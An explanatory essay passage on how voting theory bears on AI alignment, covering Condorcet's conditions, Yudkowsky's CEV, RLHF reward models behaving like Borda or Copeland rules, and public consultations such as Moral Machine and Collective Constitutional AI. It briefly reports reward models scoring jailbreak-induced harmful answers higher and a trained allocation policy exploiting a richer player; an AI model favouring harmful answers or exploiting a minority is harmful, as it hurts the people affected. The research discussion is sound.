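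For example, a reform might give two of three voters a gain of 3 each and the third a loss of 4. Each voter has a one-in-ten chance of having learned whether he or she will gain, and otherwise knows only that one of the three will lose. To an uninformed voter, the reform has an expected value of (2/3) × 3 − (1/3) × 4, or about 0.67, so it looks attractive.

Suppose an uninformed voter, Ann, expects other uninformed voters to vote no. Her vote matters only if the other two voters split, which means one of them has voted yes after learning that he gains. That person takes one of the two winning places, so Ann's chance of losing rises from 33% to about 47%. The reform is then worth about −0.32 to her, and she votes no. The other uninformed voters reason the same way, and the reform passes only in the 1% of cases in which both winners know that they gain.

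The example also has a better outcome, in which Ann expects uninformed voters to vote yes. A split then means that one of the others has learned that he will lose, so she knows she will gain and votes yes too. But the rules do not ensure that voters will expect this. In Condorcet's model, another person's yes is a reason to think better of a proposal, but it can be a reason to think worse of it when one person's gain may come at another's expense. Adding up votes in that case does not combine what the voters know.

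### Checking the conditions without the right answer

The remainder of a large vote is good evidence about the common good only if several conditions hold. One can check some of them more fully than others without already knowing the right answer.

| Condition | What one can check |
|---|---|
| The question has an answer that does not depend on the vote | What the question asks |
| Voters are answering that question | Their stated reasons, and how closely their votes follow their own interests |
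| Voters do not simply copy a few leaders | Whether the same people always vote together, and whether they change sides when a leader does |
| Ignorance is about equally common on each side | Tests of political knowledge in different groups |
| Voters are right more than half of the time on this question | Nothing in the votes themselves |

The checks on the middle three conditions are imperfect but useful. For example, Kendall and Matsusaka's study of Californian ballot propositions is evidence about which question voters were answering. Voting records can reveal a disciplined bloc, but they cannot show whether people agree because they all know the answer or because they have all made the same mistake.

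The last condition is the hardest to check because voters who are usually wrong can produce the same split as voters who are usually right. If 1,001 independent voters are each right 45% of the time, they will typically divide about 550 to 450, as they would at 55%, but with the majority on the wrong side. More votes make the estimate of the split more precise, but they do not show which side is correct. That requires other evidence, such as the judgement of experts, whose errors may also be correlated.

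A town could also ask voters to predict things that can be checked later, such as what a stadium will cost or whether a toll will reduce traffic. If it kept a record of the answers, it could find out whether its majorities do better than a coin toss on those subjects. It would still have to assume that the same people are equally accurate on questions that can't be checked this way, including many of the questions about the common good that Rousseau wanted them to vote on.

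## From 2004: one objective for an AI system out of many people's preferences

Cancelling removes voters' errors only if the errors point in different directions. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed correcting people's errors before combining their wishes. He wanted a goal for a future AI system far more capable than any human, and he did not want its programmers to impose their morality on everyone else. Chatbot developers face a more modest version of the problem because they train one system on the choices of many people who disagree.

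### Acting only where wishes agree

Yudkowsky distinguishes a person's decision from his volition. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is for A and his volition is for B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. The AI system he proposes would predict what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to their own ideals and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act where these predicted wishes agree.

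Agreement in this sense differs from a majority vote because it depends on how strongly people hold a wish as well as how many share it, and it decreases with opposition. A weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. For example, if 60 people each have a preference of strength 1 and ten opponents each have one of strength 6, the two sides are equal. Yudkowsky also thought that blocking agreement should be easier than creating it, and that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing about one particular future. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a reference page on a discussion forum, quotes his explanation that the system should act only on the coherent parts of what people want and keep other acceptable options open.

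Rousseau also held that people always want their own good but do not always see it. The main difference is that in Rousseau's sentence opposed private wills cancel out, leaving the general will, while in Yudkowsky's scheme opposition leaves the system with less to act on. If, after full reflection, 60 of the town's 100 people still wanted a higher speed limit and 40 objected just as strongly, subtracting votes would leave 20 in favour of raising it. There would probably be too little agreement for Yudkowsky's system to act, so it would leave the decision to the town.

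His rule comes closest to Rousseau's note about d'Argenson, in which all interests agree by opposing each person's interest. A system that gives objections extra weight would reject any proposal to let one citizen use a shared road without paying, because everyone else would object. Like the note, it would not settle how to divide the cost if citizens disagreed.

Rousseau did not want citizens to communicate before voting, while Yudkowsky wanted the prediction to include how people would influence one another. Rousseau also thought that an outvoted citizen learns he was mistaken, but Yudkowsky wrote that the output would have "no moral authority" and that he himself would have no obligation to change his mind if he disagreed with it. Yudkowsky's answer to dissenters is more honest, though they would still be subject to the result.

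Giving objections extra weight protects whatever is already in place, as Calhoun's veto did. While writing, Yudkowsky saw a form of this problem in his own rules about agreement, which might make it too hard to replace the programmers' first design. He added a passage that moves those rules to a possible later stage.

Yudkowsky also admitted the danger of a "tyranny of the extrapolated majority". If 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after reflection, they might exclude the other 20% or allow the torture of artificial minds. He refused to prevent this with a list of rights, because the programmers who wrote it would be deciding for humanity. At most, he would let a "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome and switch the system off. The 20% would therefore depend mainly on the decency of the rest. He had only an intuition that people would be decent enough, and he called it worthless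 as evidence. The two main problems LessWrong lists with the whole proposal are that it would be extremely difficult to implement and that human values may not converge.

### From 60% of the labels to 98% of the answers

Developers who want to use people's preferences today work with choices that people actually make. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey what social choice theory has established about it. In outline, it works as follows:

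1. A language model produces two answers to the same prompt.
2. A person marks the better one. Developers pool many such labels from many people.
3. They use the labels to train a reward model, which gives every answer a single score.
4. They adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The third step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted share of people who prefer A is

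P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. With only two answers, the best fit makes each answer's predicted share equal its share of the labels. If 60% of the labels favour A, A's score is higher than the other answer's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

The gap is the same whether 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, or everyone is unsure and chooses A 60% of the time. It is also the same if the labels are judgements instead of preferences. Suppose 100 people independently judge which answer gives the correct date for a battle, and each is right 60% of the time. By Condorcet's formula, a result of 60 to 40 puts the odds that A is correct at about 3,300 to 1 (1.5^20), so a chatbot should nearly always give A. If the labels only show that 60 people like formal answers and 40 like casual ones,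 they give no evidence that either style is correct. Halpern and colleagues point out that the method implicitly treats disagreement as noise around a shared standard, even when people want different things.

In the fourth step, the language model's objective is its average score minus a penalty. The penalty is a weight, λ, multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. Under ideal training, the solution is simple:

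new odds of A against B = old odds × e^((*r*(A) − *r*(B))/λ).

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give A or B. With a gap of 0.41, the result depends on the penalty weight.

| Penalty weight λ | Old odds multiplied by | Share of answers that are A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98% |

At a weight of 1, the system reproduces the division among the labels. At 0.1, it behaves almost like simple majority rule, and the 40% get their preferred answer one time in fifty or sixty. People choose the weight for technical reasons, such as keeping the text fluent, but it also determines how much a minority's preference affects what the system does.

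The result also depends on the starting model. If it gives A only 1% of the time, training with a penalty weight of 0.1 raises that to just 37%, even though 60% of people prefer A. The labels can favor a different answer from the text on which developers first trained the model, and the penalty weight determines how much each affects the result.

### The Borda count inside the reward model

With more than two answers, the reward model need not follow the majority. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count if there are unlimited labels, people compare every pair equally often, and the reward model can give each answer any score. Other researchers had found closely related results for ranking in general. Real training data are far sparser, so it is unknown how closely actual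 reward models match this ideal case.

The proof relies on the fact that, at the best fit, each answer's average predicted share against the other answers equals its actual average share. If the prediction were too low, raising the answer's score would improve the fit. A higher score raises the predicted share against every other answer, so answers with a higher average share must have higher scores. That average share is the Borda count on a different scale.

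Suppose 51 people rank three answers A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, so it wins every majority vote. Under the Borda count, with 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third, B wins with 149 points to A's 102 and C's 49. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these preferences puts B's score about 0.71 above A's, which implies that 67% of people prefer B to A, when only 49% do. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and equal starting odds, the trained system gives B about 99.9% of the time.

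B looks like a reasonable compromise, since A is the last choice of 49 people and B is nobody's. But C may be only a clumsy paraphrase of B, which would explain why all 100 people rank it just below B. In that case, including C adds no information about how strongly anyone feels about A. Without C in the comparisons, A would have scored slightly higher than B, and the trained system would have given A about 60% of the time. This is Daunou's old objection, and it is more serious for language models than for elections because a model can produce any number of paraphrases.

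Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia and colleagues, who give less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. Their guarantee assumes that small changes in wording change few people's choices, and it depends on how one measures the distance between two answers. The fix would not help in this example, because all 100 people prefer B to its paraphrase. B would still come first even if B and C shared the weight of a single answer.

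Many developers instead replace the labels for each pair with the majority's choice before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this leads to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of pairwise votes they win. A wins two, B one and C none, so A comes first. So a step that looks like routine data cleaning decides which answer the same 100 people get. An and Du (2026) argue more generally in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers who choose a training formula also choose a voting rule, often without meaning to.

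Voters can manipulate the Borda count by misreporting their preferences, as Borda knew. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the people who label answers have an incentive to do the same. A paid worker may not care enough to do so, but an organised group of users might.

Pooling can also combine answers to different questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which half of the labels marked the more helpful and honest answer and the other half marked the less harmful one. They tested how often a reward model gave the higher score to a harmful answer to a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to trick a chatbot into helping with something dangerous. This happened 52% of the time after training on the helpfulness labels alone, 4% on the harmlessness labels alone, and 25% on both.

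They also trained a version that estimates a range of possible scores for each answer. When they ranked answers by a value near the bottom of that range, the rate fell to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. This ranking gives extra weight to possible objections, much as Yudkowsky wanted. They did not test chatbots trained to raise these scores.

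### When everyone agrees and the score disagrees

If every voter prefers one option to another, every standard voting rule ranks the preferred option higher. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that a linear reward model can fail to do so. Such a model describes each answer by a list of numbers and computes its score as a weighted sum of them. The weights are set in training and are the same for all answers, so changing one answer's score changes others too.

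Their example uses two numbers per answer, which could stand for detail and warmth. Suppose 60 people value both equally, while 40 dislike detail and do not care about warmth.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to each of the 60 | Value to each of the 40 | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near-copy of the third | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Slightly below 0 |

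The two groups rank the first three answers in opposite orders. Evenly spaced scores fit these labels best, and a weight of about 0.27 on detail and zero on warmth produces them. The near-copy has slightly less detail and slightly more warmth than the third answer. All 100 people prefer the near-copy, but the reward model ranks it lower because warmth has no weight. The full example also includes near-copies of the first two answers, so that adding copies hardly changes the weights.

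Training fits all comparisons at once as well as possible, and large differences between answers affect the fit more than tiny ones. The unanimous preference concerns a tiny difference, so it has almost no influence on the weights. The example also breaks a second condition, which is that if a majority's preferences on all pairs form a consistent ranking that the model could represent, the model should adopt that ranking. Here 60 people share such a ranking, and the reward model departs from it.

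Ge and colleagues proved that both failures can occur with any training formula in a broad class that includes Bradley–Terry. Training on majority choices instead of individual labels fixes the second failure but not the first. No rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can always respect unanimous preferences in a linear model, because it treats a majority of 51 the same as a majority of 100.

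They therefore proposed a procedure that builds a ranking from the top down, filling each place with the answer that wins the most pairwise votes among those that could go there. At each step it considers only rankings that a linear model can represent and that respect every unanimous preference. This meets both conditions, and a computer can do it efficiently. But it requires knowing which way the majority leans on every pair and which pairs are unanimous, and developers usually collect only a few labels from each person.

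Real reward models are much more flexible than a weighted sum, but Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) found in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that extra flexibility does not guarantee unanimity. Unanimity can still fail if the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or if it comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer and limits on its parameters. Their counterexample for polynomials of degree *d* needs *d*(*d* + 1) + 2 answers, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10, so a more flexible model needs a larger set of answers before this particular failure appears. None of these theorems shows how often large reward models violate unanimity in practice.

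Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the failure matters even though thousands of people rarely agree perfectly, because the "voters" can be principles. Some developers have answers compared according to a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and two or three principles often agree. Under the theorem, an answer can then be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher score.

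They also found that choosing the data differently might help. In an idealised setting where the compared answers differ by equal amounts and equally often in every direction, linear reward models respect unanimity again under suitable assumptions, though they may still depart from a consistent majority ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) imposes the conditions directly, as constraints on the scores. Where majorities form a cycle, its method deletes some majority comparisons until the rest are consistent, but never a unanimous one. Condorcet proposed a similar method, dropping the weakest majorities.

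### Cycles and lotteries

No set of scores can represent a majority cycle. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the scores would have to satisfy *r*(A) > *r*(B) > *r*(C) > *r*(A), which is impossible. Suppose a third of people rank the answers A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, as though people were evenly divided on every pair.

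One alternative is to assign each answer a probability instead of choosing a single winner. Germain Kreweras introduced one way to do this, the maximal lottery, and Peter Fishburn developed it. The probabilities are set so that no rival answer can beat the lottery on average. This means that when answers drawn from the lottery are compared with any rival, their average net vote against it is never negative.

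In Condorcet's cycle of 60 voters, B beats C by 24 votes, C beats A by 10 and A beats B by 6. The maximal lottery chooses A 60% of the time, B 25% and C 15%. Against B, it wins by 6 votes in the 60% of draws that choose A and loses by 24 in the 15% that choose C, so its average gain and loss cancel at 3.6 votes each. Its gains and losses also cancel against A and against C. The Borda count and Condorcet's own repair both chose B, but the lottery gives the highest probability to A.

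Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues published in 2024, applies this idea to language models. Developers train a model to predict what share of people would prefer one answer to another. They then train the language model against versions of itself, aiming for a system whose answers no other system could beat on average. If the list of answers is fixed and there is no penalty for departing from the starting model, the ideal result is a maximal lottery. The method doesn't reduce the comparisons to one score per answer, so it can keep all of them even when they form a cycle.

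Both ideas have drawbacks. When the lottery mixes, two people who ask the same question may get different answers purely by chance. That may be fine for a poem but hard to defend for legal advice. When one answer beats every other, the lottery always chooses it. In the example with 51 and 49 people, it always chooses A, no matter how many paraphrases of B anyone adds, and the 49 get nothing. Halpern and colleagues add that exact copies of an answer do not affect the lottery, but near-copies can, however small the differences. Training against a changing opponent is also more complicated than raising a fixed score.

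### How much welfare the labels can lose

A label records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. For the others, this information may determine whether they can afford to go.

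Suppose 80% of users get a value of 0.1 from an answer that leaves out the grants and 0 from one that includes them. The other 20% get 1 from the answer that includes the grants and 0 from the one that leaves them out. Including the grants gives an average value of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for leaving them out. But 80% of the labels favour leaving them out, so the two scores differ by ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and equal starting odds, the trained system mentions the grants about once in a million answers. A maximal lottery would never mention them.

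Better training on the same labels cannot solve this problem. If the 80% had the strong preference and the 20% the weak one, everyone would make the same choices, so the labels would be identical, but leaving the grants out would be best on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons alone. Bradley–Terry training does recover it if people differ from the average randomly and in the same pattern for every answer. The Pell Grant case breaks this condition because opinions differ far more about the grants than about other content.

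Distortion measures the possible loss. It is the largest ratio, among all sets of values that fit the labels, of the highest average value any system could achieve to the average value the chosen method achieves. For the values above, always leaving out the grants gives a ratio of 0.20/0.08, or 2.5. The distortion is higher than that, since the 80% might care even less.

Inconsistent choices can limit the worst case. If people choose their less preferred answer more often when the difference is small, the proportions in the labels provide some information about how much they care. In the standard model, values lie between 0 and 1, and a number η describes how reliably people choose the answer they value more. When two answers differ in value by 0.1, people choose the preferred one 73% of the time if η is 10 and more than 99% of the time if η is 50. A higher η makes the labels more consistent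 but less informative about how much people care.

Halpern and colleagues report results that Gölz and colleagues proved about this model in 2025. If each person labels a single pair and η is large, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about η/2, and Nash learning achieves this limit. A system that always gives the answer with the highest Bradley–Terry score has a worst-case distortion of at least about η, and possibly as much as a multiple of η². Nash learning keeps its advantage when developers penalize a system for moving away from its starting model, as long as one compares it only with systems that stay equally close to that model.

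These results favour Nash learning, but they concern worst cases, and a method with a better worst case can still do worse on a particular question. Even the best possible guarantee is weak when people choose reliably. At an η of 50, the best system could still produce roughly 25 times as much average value as the one people get. People can also dispute whether average value is the right goal. Like Harsanyi's sum with equal weights, it requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss, and it ignores how the gains are distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but many people would prefer the first.

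Collecting more information from each person may help more than changing the formula. With one label per person, a population where everyone is indifferent looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, under certain structural assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover how preferences vary across the population. Other researchers have asked people to choose the best of three answers or recorded how long they take to decide.

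A second label from each person helps show whether the 60–40 division reflects disagreement or uncertainty. If 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, everyone gives the same answer when asked to compare A and B twice. If everyone is unsure and independently chooses A 60% of the time, only 52% give the same answer twice (0.6² + 0.4²). People may remember and repeat their first answer, so it is safer to ask about a different pair, but the developers then need a theory of how preferences on one pair relate to preferences on another.

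## From 2018: public votes on AI behaviour and protection for minorities

People who label answers for a reward model may not realise that their choices are pooled like votes. Since 2018, researchers and developers have also used websites, games and online consultations to ask the public openly how AI systems should behave. They have combined the answers in different ways, some of which give people who disagree with the majority much more protection than others do.

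### Averaging 1.3 million voters

The Moral Machine website showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked them to choose between two outcomes, such as hitting a barrier and killing the passengers or driving on and killing pedestrians. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues used 18,254,285 of these choices, made by 1,303,778 people, to build a system that could decide any dilemma of this kind (*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, 2017, presented at a conference in 2018).

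They described each outcome by a list of numbers, *x*, covering such things as whether passengers or pedestrians die, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and how many children, doctors or dogs are among the victims. For each voter they estimated a list of weights, *β*, which gives outcome *x* a score of *β* · *x*. The probability that the voter chooses *x* over another outcome *z* is Φ(*β* · (*x* − *z*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as the score of *x* increases relative to that of *z*. They then averaged all voters' weights, and the system chooses the outcome that scores highest on the averaged weights.

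This shortcut agreed with a Borda count of the voters' estimated rankings in 98.2% of test cases with two outcomes and 95.1% of those with ten. Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that the outcome the averaged model scores highest is an acceptable winner under plurality rule, the Borda count and most other common rules. The rules agree only because a single list of weights has already replaced 1.3 million different ones, so the result only seems to answer Riker's objection that fair rules disagree.

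Each voter made only about 14 choices, perhaps hastily, and Noothigattu and colleagues expected much of this noise to cancel out, though prejudices that most voters share would not. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that judging a car's decisions by such data treats survey answers as a proxy for moral facts. If most voters care less about saving old people, old people can be outvoted on whether a car should spare them. Their main protection is that the system is meant to decide only when no technical measure can avoid the accident and no legal rule settles the matter.

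Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined what averaging does to a minority. They assumed that everyone in a group has the same weights and treated each group's weights as an arrow. Two groups whose arrows are at an angle φ disagree about a random pair of outcomes with probability φ/180°. The averaged arrow lies between the two, closer to the majority's. If the minority makes up a share α of the population, the angle ψ between the average and the majority's arrow satisfies

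tan ψ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ),

and the minority wins a share ψ/φ of the disputed cases.

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes won by a 40% minority | Disputes won by a 20% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 40% | 20% |
| 90° | 50% | 37% | 16% |
| 150° | 83% | 26% | 6% |

Averaging treats the minority better than a separate majority vote on each dilemma, which would give it nothing. But the minority's share under averaging falls as the groups' views diverge, which is when it has the most to lose.

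These figures also assume that everyone answers honestly. When the two groups' arrows are 90° apart, a majority of 60% can tilt its reported arrow about 42° away from the minority's. This exactly cancels the minority's pull, so the average points where the majority really wants it. Feffer and colleagues found that if the groups reach an equilibrium in which neither gains by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute, though such an equilibrium does not always exist.

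One alternative they discuss is random dictatorship, which draws one voter by lot and follows that voter's opinion. A 40% minority would win 40% of disputes, and nobody would gain by lying. But the car would occasionally act on the views of someone almost everybody disagrees with.

### A policy trained to win elections

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system to win players' votes for its rule for dividing a common fund. In each round, one of four players received ten coins and the other three all received the same amount, which was ten or fewer. Each player decided how many coins to put into the fund, which grew by 60% before it was divided. If the fund was divided equally, each coin contributed returned 0.4 coins to every player, so the group gained 0.6 coins but the contributor lost 0.6.

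The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, then trained the system to win the simulated votes. 2,508 people played under the resulting rule and one of three standard rules, then voted on which they wanted to play again. The AI system's rule received 66.2% of the votes against equal shares, 60.8% against a rule that returned each player's own contribution plus growth, and 54.5% against a rule that rewarded players according to the proportion of their coins they contributed. The AI system's rule combined elements of these rules, rewarding poorer players for contributing a large proportion of what they had and returning almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half.

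The three poorer players could outvote the richer one. A second system, trained on simulated players who only maximised their own earnings, exploited this by paying mostly the poorer three. In games with real people, the richer player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. Of 736 people who tried both systems' rules, 57.2% preferred the first system's.

The minority in this game was protected because the majority needed its money. The election also protected it somewhat, since a rule with one vote out of four had a one-in-four chance of being used in the final round. A minority with nothing to withhold would have less protection in an ordinary majority vote. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could produce a tyranny of the majority if people used it more generally, and suggest adding protection for minorities to the training objective.

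### Agreement across opinion groups

The AI company Anthropic trains its models partly by constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write such a list. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

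*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the project. The organisers did not adopt every statement that had a majority. Polis sorts people into groups by how they vote, and in this case it found two. For each statement, it estimates the share of each group that agrees and multiplies the shares together, so a statement scores highly only if it has strong support in both groups.

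| Statement | Large group in favour | Small group in favour | Total in favour | Product of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 30% | 78 of 100 | 0.27 |
| Second | 70% | 70% | 70 of 100 | 0.49 |

The second statement has less support overall but does better on this test. In the actual consultation, the groups could not agree that an AI system should put the common good above individual rights, or that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare, so neither statement became a principle. The two consultation statements are contraries, since someone can reject both and want the system to weigh the two aims case by case.

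The researchers rewrote the successful statements as principles and trained a model on them. On a test covering nine social characteristics, it showed less bias than a model trained on Anthropic's own principles, and it did equally well in language and mathematics. These results are encouraging, but they do not show that the model carried out each of the public's wishes. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had investigated how far a model trained this way follows any specific principle in its constitution.

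Requiring agreement across groups protects a minority only if the software recognises it as a group. If 5% of participants belong to a small religion but otherwise vote like everyone else, the software counts them as members of the larger groups. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) warn in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that if one Republican and one Democrat share an unusual opinion, some methods may treat it as a bridge between the parties, although it represents neither. The requirement also works partly like Calhoun's veto, because when the groups block a statement, the developer's existing training still determines how the model behaves.

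OpenAI kept more of the decision for itself, consulting the public without holding a binding vote. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to prompts on which values differ, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they did not, OpenAI changed some passages and left others as they were. The company could therefore side with a minority against the other participants, but it could also overrule a majority.

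### Statements written for a group

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published the Habermas Machine, a system that helps a small group write a statement on a political question. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of democratic discussion. As Revel and Pénigaud explain, it works as follows:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion.
2. A language model drafts several statements meant to express the group's common position.
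3. A reward model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule selects the best ones.
4. People rank these, and the same rule picks a winner.
5. Everyone criticises the winner, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms.

The rule is the Schulze method, which chooses the option that beats all others if there is one. If there is a cycle, it also compares indirect victories by their weakest link. In Condorcet's example with 60 voters, A beats B with 33 votes, B beats C with 42, and C beats A with 35. B's indirect victory over A therefore has a strength of 35, which exceeds A's 33, and B wins. The method also prevents near-identical drafts from distorting the result, provided everyone ranks them next to each other. Paraphrases cause this distortion in a reward model that follows the Borda count.

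In trials with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Three members of a typical five-person group can still outvote the other two, but the second round lets the minority criticise the first draft. The researchers found that the revised statements reflected dissenters' criticisms. The final statement was not binding, so outvoted members lost only the chance to define the group's position.

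Generative Social Choice, proposed by Fish and colleagues in 2023, produces a list of *k* statements, rather than a single one, to represent *n* people. It guarantees representation to any group of at least *n*/*k* people with sufficiently similar views, assuming that a language model can predict people's ratings and write suitable statements. With 100 people and five statements, this means that no group of 20 or more would all rate the same unlisted statement above everything on the list.

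This is proportional representation for opinions, much as Hare's scheme was for candidates. It guarantees nothing to a group of 19, and whoever chooses the length of the list decides how small a minority can be and still qualify. The full method may also add little that people notice. Revel and Pénigaud report that participants liked its statements about as much as those produced by a simple request to a language model.

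### Training for the worst-off group

A developer who wants one model for everybody can also change what training maximises. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) argues that a single reward model cannot represent groups with different preferences, and that giving each group its own reward model is not enough, because something still has to combine them. It borrows the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, which judges a result by how the worst-off do. If *F*ᵤ(π) is the average score that group *u*'s reward model gives to a system π, training looks for the system that maximises

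min over groups *u* of *F*ᵤ(π), minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Suppose 60 people want formal answers and 40 want casual ones. Each group values its favourite style at 1, the other group's at 0, and a plain style at 0.55.

| Style | Value to the 60 | Value to the 40 | Average value | Value to the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Casual | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
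| Plain | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Maximising the average would make every answer formal. Leaving aside the penalty, the new rule makes every answer plain. This is also better than alternating evenly between formal and casual answers, which would give each group only 0.5. In the experiments, the method raised the success rate for minority groups by more than 33% compared with ordinary training, without making the majority groups worse off.

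The protection can greatly reduce the average value because it ignores the size of the groups. With 99 people on one side and one on the other, the rule would still choose the plain style, and the average value would fall from 0.99 to 0.55. Suppose another person values only answers in verse. If the developers count this person as a group, the rule gives about 35% of all answers in verse, because only that share gives everyone the same value, 0.35. Otherwise, it gives none. Developers can let an algorithm find the groups in the data, but they still have to decide how many groups it should look for.

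A less obvious difficulty is that comparisons show only the differences between a group's scores. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores would not change the choices its reward model predicts, but it would make the group look much better off, so training would neglect it. To identify the worst-off group, someone must put all the groups on a common scale. This is again Harsanyi's problem of comparing people, which majority voting avoids.

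*MPO* (2025) relates the rule to training on a weighted sum of the groups' scores. Always choosing the weights that minimise the sum puts all the weight on the worst-off group. According to *MPO*, both approaches have practical limitations, and the paper proposes combining models that developers have already trained for different preferences.

Developers could also give each group its own model. The 60 would then get formal answers and the 40 casual ones, so the average value would be 1 and nobody would be outvoted. But each group would need enough data to train a model, someone would have to assign people to groups, and anyone who differed from the rest of their group would be outvoted within it. Giving each person their own model would solve the last problem, but it would be much harder to get enough data for each model.

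### Showing disagreement instead of settling it

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways a model can represent a range of views. It can set out all the reasonable answers in one reply, let the user steer it towards a viewpoint, or give each answer as often as people in some population hold it. Asked whether eating meat is wrong, the first kind of model would explain the main positions. The second would argue from, say, a Buddhist perspective on request. The third would defend meat-eating in 70% of its replies if 70% of the population did.

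Sorensen and colleagues also reported evidence that standard preference training can make a model's spread of answers less like that of a human population. This fits the arithmetic of reward models, which can turn a 60–40 split among labels into a 98–2 split among answers. Filtering the data can have a similar effect. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that datasets often leave out examples on which labellers disagree, which removes the cases where values conflict. Neuman (2026) warns in *Justice After Identity* that one moderate answer can hide several clusters of people with incompatible values.

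Each kind of pluralism has weaknesses. A model that lists all reasonable views needs someone to decide which are reasonable, and its replies may be long and unhelpful. A model that follows the user's viewpoint may tell people only what they already believe. A model that matches how a population's answers are distributed needs someone to choose the population, and it works badly for questions of fact. If 30% of people give the wrong date for a battle, a chatbot should not give that date 30% of the time.

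Current models may also be poor at noticing when these methods are needed. Bao and colleagues wrote 91 prompts in which aims conflict, the people affected disagree, or essential information is missing. They judged that four models recognised the difficulty and handled it suitably in only 13.7% of 364 replies. They present this as a demonstration, not an estimate of how often models fail in ordinary use.

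### Whether there should be one objective at all

All these methods build an objective from people's preferences or opinions. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this starting point in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that preferences leave out much of what people value, and that some values cannot be placed on a single scale. They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards that suit its social role and that the people concerned could agree on. For example, a good tutor teaches a pupil to do the homework, even if the pupil would prefer the tutor to do it.

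This explains why an AI tutor should not simply maximise approval, and why the right standard for a tutor may not suit a comedy writer. But people also disagree about standards. Some parents want a tutor to drill children and others want it to let them explore, so agreeing on its role may require the same voting rules as combining preferences did.

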